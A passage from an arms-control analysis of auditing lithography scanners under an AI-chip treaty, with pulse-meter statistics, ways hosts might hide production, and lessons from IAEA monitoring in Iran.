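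A host has ways around this weakness. It can retrain its model every week on its real, unreported data. It can also have a physics simulator guide each step of the generator, as Banad and Sharif recommend for honest uses. The crudest option is to generate many candidates and discard those that fail a physics check. Banad and Sharif object that this wastes computing power when most candidates fail, but a forger needs only one good record per wafer and could easily spare the computing power.

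The verifier's best defense is to limit the host's time and information for forging records. Hourly checkpoints would commit the host to its false readings before other tools had measured the wafers, and signing at the sensor would force it to forge the readings while the scanner ran. The verifier could also keep some tests secret so that the host cannot train against them. It could publish a hash of each secret test in advance and reveal the test later, to show that it did not invent the test after seeing the data.

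Small falsifications remain difficult to catch. A host that wants to hide 5% of its exposures can print normally, drop the records of the hidden wafers and correct the rest. The lens would warm about 5% more than the declared exposures explain, so the host would subtract that much from the readings. Even if its heating model were wrong by a tenth, the remaining error would be only 0.5% of the lens's warming. The verifier would need a heating model more accurate than that, and the 2026 work on EUV wafers suggests that such models are hard to build. Pulse counts are a better defence against small falsifications.

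No published experiment seems to have tested forged scanner data against detectors, so nobody knows whether forgers or detectors have the advantage. A trial would be fairly cheap. A fab outside any treaty could provide three months of sensor data from one scanner, and one team could use the best tools available to hide known amounts of production in it. A second team would then look for the changes without knowing which weeks had been altered. The trial should repeat the search on unaltered data, because a test that produced false alarms at honest fabs every month would be useless.

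## Running an audit from declaration to finding

No treaty body has audited a lithography scanner, and nobody appears to have published a procedure for doing so. The audit steps below adapt nuclear safeguards and checks on exported AI chips. They use the example scanner, and the meter errors are assumptions that a trial in a real fab would have to replace with measured values.

| Step | Decision to make | Sign that it has gone wrong |
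|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory | Is the list of scanners complete enough to start? | The vendor shipped a machine that the host did not declare |
| 2. Baseline visit | Which readings are normal for each scanner? | Later readings fall below the baseline in every state |
| 3. Installation and test | Accept the meter or send it back? | Its count disagrees with a box of wafers that inspectors timed |
| 4. Routine checkpoints | Is a late checkpoint a fault or a gap? | The count goes backwards, or lateness becomes a habit |
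| 5. Reconciliation | Is the unexplained use large enough to ask about? | The same scanner shows a small surplus every month |
| 6. Unannounced visits | Which fab, and on which day? | Guards delay the inspectors; an "idle" scanner has a warm lens |
| 7. Inquiry | Does the host's explanation match a record it does not control? | The explanation changes as the host learns what the verifier knows |
| 8. Finding | Consistent, inconsistent or unresolved? | Every case ends as unresolved |

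### From the inventory to a working meter

Inspectors can confirm only what they already have a record of. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) therefore propose in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the company hand over serial numbers, a floor plan and shipping records before the visit. For scanners, the verifier should compare the host's list with the scanner vendor's and the laser maker's records. If a laser was delivered to a fab that declared no matching scanner, the verifier should ask for an explanation.

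A serial-number label is weak evidence of a machine's identity. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the American server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China. The men allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working replicas that carried copied serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A convincing replica of a scanner would be harder to build, but a fab could move a good machine and leave a worn-out one in its place with the good one's label.

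Inspectors should watch every declared scanner print a box of 25 wafers. On the example machine, a portable pulse meter should count 2,400 bursts and about 885,000 pulses. After technicians install the permanent meter, inspectors repeat the test, and the two meters should agree. If the host declares a scanner broken or in storage, inspectors seal its power switch instead.

The baseline visit should last about two weeks, because the verifier also needs to know how often the laser fires without printing.

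### Unexplained use

At the end of each month, the verifier compares each meter with the declared exposures:

$$U = M - D - A, \qquad \sigma_U = \sqrt{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_D^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

Here $U$ is the unexplained use, $M$ is the metered use, $D$ is the use the declared exposures should have needed, and $A$ is the agreed allowance for calibration and other firing that prints nothing. Each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in one of these quantities, and the second formula holds only if the errors are independent.

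Nuclear inspectors use a similar quantity called material unaccounted for, or MUF. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, which quotes the IAEA's glossary, defines it as

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

where $PB$ is the stock at the start, $X$ the additions, $Y$ the removals and $PE$ the stock at the end. A positive MUF means that material is missing from the stock, whereas a positive $U$ means that the scanner used more light or power than its declared work required.

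If a nuclear site holds separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, its material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and an inspector needs to investigate any other value. If the site handles powder or gas, measurement errors make a non-zero MUF normal. A scanner produces evidence of both kinds. The module numbers its records, so a single missing number is a problem. Pulses and kilowatt-hours are subject to measurement error, as powder is, so the verifier has to judge any difference against $\sigma_U$.

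The treaty must then specify how large a difference matters. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an IAEA advisory group identified four numbers to settle: the quantity that matters, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. For scanners, two thresholds seem sensible. The verifier asks questions informally if $U$ exceeds $2\sigma_U$, and a formal inquiry begins if it exceeds $3\sigma_U$. With one test a year on each of 343 scanners with honest records, chance alone would produce about eight rounds of informal questions a year and one formal inquiry every two years.

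### A year in which 5% of exposures are undeclared

Suppose the example scanner prints 134.6 million exposures in a year and the host declares 95% of them. The undeclared 6.7 million exposures are enough for 2,336 finished wafers. The laser also fires for five minutes a day during calibration, and the verifier allows for exactly that much.

The table assumes that the pulse meter is accurate to 0.1%, that inspectors know the pulses per exposure to within 1%, and that the allowance is uncertain by 20%. For electricity, it assumes that the meters are accurate to 0.5% and that inspectors know the laser's energy per exposure to within 2%. As in the earlier illustration, the laser draws 30 kW while firing and the rest of the scanner draws a steady 100 kW. The table also assumes that inspectors can estimate the pulse count to within 10% from wear on returned laser chambers. The figures are rounded.

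| Evidence | Metered | Expected from declared exposures | Allowance | Unexplained | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding $3\sigma_U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser pulses (billions) | 50.2 | 47.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 98% |
| Laser's electricity (MWh) | 69.8 | 65.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 32% |
| Whole scanner's electricity (MWh) | 946 | 941 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1% |
| Chamber wear (billions of pulses) | 50.2 | 47.1 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 5.1 | Under 1% |

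Only the pulse meter would reliably lead to a formal inquiry, though the laser's electricity use would probably prompt a question. Counting replaced chambers would reveal nothing, because a chamber rated for 70 billion pulses would last the year whether or not the host cheated.

The errors in the pulse row are mostly fixed percentages, so a twelve-month audit gives about as clear a result as a one-month audit. If inspectors knew the pulses per exposure only to 3%, the standard deviation would rise to 1.4 billion and the chance of a formal inquiry would fall to about 10%, however long the audit ran.

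The result depends heavily on the allowance. A host might negotiate 24 minutes a day instead of five by arguing that repairs and gas changes need generous test firing. That is less than 2% of the day, but it covers 3.15 billion pulses a year, slightly more than the 3.14 billion gap between metered pulses and declared exposures. The unexplained use, previously equivalent to 2,336 wafers, would fall to about zero. The host should log each calibration as it happens, and the verifier should replace the fixed allowance with the number of pulses the meter recorded during the logged calibrations, provided that those pulses do not look like wafer exposures.

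### When two meters share one weakness

Agreement between the pulse meter and the electricity meter is stronger evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose each meter estimates the hidden share as 5%, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the errors are independent, the average of the two has a standard deviation of 1.4%, and the result is 3.5 standard deviations from zero. If both errors have the same cause, averaging doesn't reduce the standard deviation, and the result is only 2.5 standard deviations from zero. The auditor would open a formal inquiry in the first case but only ask an informal question in the second.

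These two meters share a cause of error, because the laser's firing time per exposure depends on stage speed. If a host secretly raised that speed from 700 to 737 mm a second, each exposure would need 5% fewer pulses and 5% less firing time, and unexplained use would be about zero on both meters.

To guard against false figures in a facility's accounts, nuclear inspectors measure a sample of items again and compare the results with the reported values, as *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* explains. The difference, called D, corrects the figure for material unaccounted for (MUF). A scanner inspector could likewise time a random sample of wafers each quarter. The sample would show 350 pulses per exposure instead of 369, which returns the unexplained use to 2.4 billion pulses. The inspector has to choose the wafers without notice, or the host could slow the stage for the test, a problem that counting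 bursts avoids.

### Visits and inquiries

Inspectors visit without notice to compare the scanners with what the host is reporting at the time. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the host has no right to refuse, and that nobody has ever used this power. Such a demand amounts to an accusation. A scanner treaty could avoid this by choosing inspection dates at random.

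If a host did its undeclared printing on 18 days a year, 12 random visits would have a 46% chance of falling on at least one of those days, and weekly visits would have a 93% chance. Scher mentions resident inspectors as a stronger option. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a fab with twenty scanners could justify one.

An inquiry begins when a result crosses the threshold. The verifier should tell the host which scanner and which weeks are in question, but not yet which meter triggered the inquiry. The host's explanation has to match something outside its control, such as a supplier's delivery record or a wafer that inspectors choose. While the inquiry is open, inspectors can visit more often. The IAEA did this after Iran changed its Fordow enrichment plant without notice, according to Crisis Group.

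### What the IAEA lost in Iran

The IAEA calls an unbroken record of a site's activity "continuity of knowledge". In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency data from some of its monitoring equipment. But the equipment kept running and the recordings stayed in Iran under seal, so the agency could in principle have reviewed them later.

In June 2022 inspectors took down the cameras and instruments at Iran's request. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency had three to four weeks to restore monitoring before a "fatal blow". Five months later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) warned that a new baseline would take considerable time and be uncertain, and that the uncertainty would grow. The agency could not rule out significant changes in Iran's activity since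 the cameras came down. By September 2025, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) stated that the lost knowledge about centrifuges and heavy water could not be restored.

The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 then caused the agency to lose track of the enriched uranium too. It could publish an estimate of the stock on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, based on Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and the plants' past operation. In November 2026 it still could not verify where that uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

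This history suggests that the treaty's rules for scanners should distinguish withheld data from missing data. It also suggests treating switching off the module as more serious than cutting its connection, because only a module that kept running has a log to check later.

Gaps in the scanner's records should also count against the host. The verifier could assume that the scanner printed at full speed during any gap, which is 160 finished wafers a day for the example scanner, and lower that figure only where another meter kept running. Without such a rule, 15 days of unexplained gaps a year would hide more than the 5% diversion in the worked example.

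Deadlines should be short. The host might have to report a gap within a day and admit inspectors within three days. After three weeks, the scanner could have made 3,360 finished wafers, so the verifier should set a new baseline instead of assuming that output stayed at its old level. The IAEA's 2025 report lists the date when inspectors last verified each of Iran's commitments. A similar public list for scanners would show how old the evidence is.

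### Breakdown or evasion

Equipment does fail, and the first report of a failure seldom settles the cause. The damage at Iran's Karaj workshop was real, although two of the four cameras appeared intact, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. But Iran did not let inspectors examine the cameras for more than two months, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*. In late September, Iran let inspectors service the agency's equipment everywhere except Karaj. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that inspectors who arrived to install new cameras could not enter the workshop, so they could not confirm that production was still stopped. Iran did not agree to replacement cameras until that December.

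How the host behaves after a module fails is better evidence of tampering than the failure itself, because an honest fab has good reason to report quickly, leave the broken module in place and accept a new one. The Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains that Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to file a special report after events such as attacks or earthquakes. A scanner treaty should include the same duty.

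The timing of gaps in a scanner's log is another clue. A host knows how close it is to its limit in the last week of a month. If a scanner had ten gaps in a year and they fell at random, the chance of at least eight falling in those weeks would be about one in 4,000. Among 343 such scanners, however, there is an 8% chance that at least one would show this pattern at random, so the pattern justifies an inquiry but not a finding.

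Seals can fill part of a gap. Crisis Group reports that when Iran moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, they remained under IAEA seal, and the agency could say that they were not operating. Until a replacement arrives, a fab whose module has failed could choose either a seal on the laser's power switch or an inspector beside the machine. If the host wants to keep printing without either, the verifier still has the pulse meter and the records of other tools, and should apply the full-speed rule to anything they don't account for.

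### What a finding can say

A finding of "consistent" means that unexplained use stayed within the threshold and the host accounted for every gap. The host could still have hidden a diversion small enough to fit within the measurement error. A finding of "inconsistent" requires at least two pieces of evidence that don't share a weakness, such as pulse counts and the wafers. Any other result is "unresolved", and the finding should state what would resolve it.

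The IAEA makes a similar distinction. It has not said that Iran diverted uranium. In a January 2026 letter, it said it would be unable to rule out diversion without reports and access, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Its Board of Governors, made up of member states, found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 and referred it to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Scanner inspectors should likewise publish their measurements and leave accusations to governments.

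Findings can have consequences that inspectors do not control. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's 2025 vote, and Iran has since accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as legal cover for military strikes. A host country that remembers this will be slower to open its fabs to inspectors.

How much the verifier can establish depends on the access the host allows. The second row of the table uses the 10% tolerance from the pulse calculations.

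| Host | What the verifier has | What it can establish for one example scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Willing | Sealed meters, hourly checkpoints, unannounced visits | Undeclared printing above about 3%, or 1,400 finished wafers a year |
| Reluctant | Daily emailed checkpoints, monthly visits, the laser maker's pulse totals | Undeclared printing above about 9%, or 4,200 finished wafers a year |
| Refuses access | Satellite images, vendors' old records, informants | Whether the fab seems to be running; a ceiling of 58,400 finished wafers a year |

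The treaty needs a rule, agreed in advance, for hosts that refuse an audit. The obvious one is to treat each known scanner as if it had printed at full capacity. Informants matter more than meters in these cases. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to their families. Governments should pay such rewards, not the inspectorate. When the US State Department offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington.

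### The order of work

Some measures need only existing records and the consent of the companies that hold them. Scanner and laser makers could give a treaty body their lists of machines, service visits and monthly pulse totals. A fab could export its exposure records each day, compute a single hash of them and send only the hash abroad, which would take a short program and reveal no secrets. The host could then no longer rewrite the records undetected at the end of the month, though they could still have been false when hashed. These measures should count as near-term by Avellar and Grunewald's standard of about a year.

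During that year, a fab in a friendly country should host a trial of the outside meters. The trial would measure the quantities assumed in the worked example, above all how much the number of pulses per exposure varies and how long lasers fire during calibration. Allowances negotiated before anyone has these figures will probably be too loose.

The next stage adds sealed pulse and power meters to working scanners, including Chinese-made ones, starting with immersion machines. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald recommend a cheap continuous check, backed by inspection visits when something looks wrong. The same arrangement suits scanners, and a small inspectorate could then concentrate on the few machines with unexplained use.

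Built-in modules come last because the vendor has to design and test each type. The outside meters should stay in place once the modules are installed, because without an independent count the verifier would again have to trust a single record.
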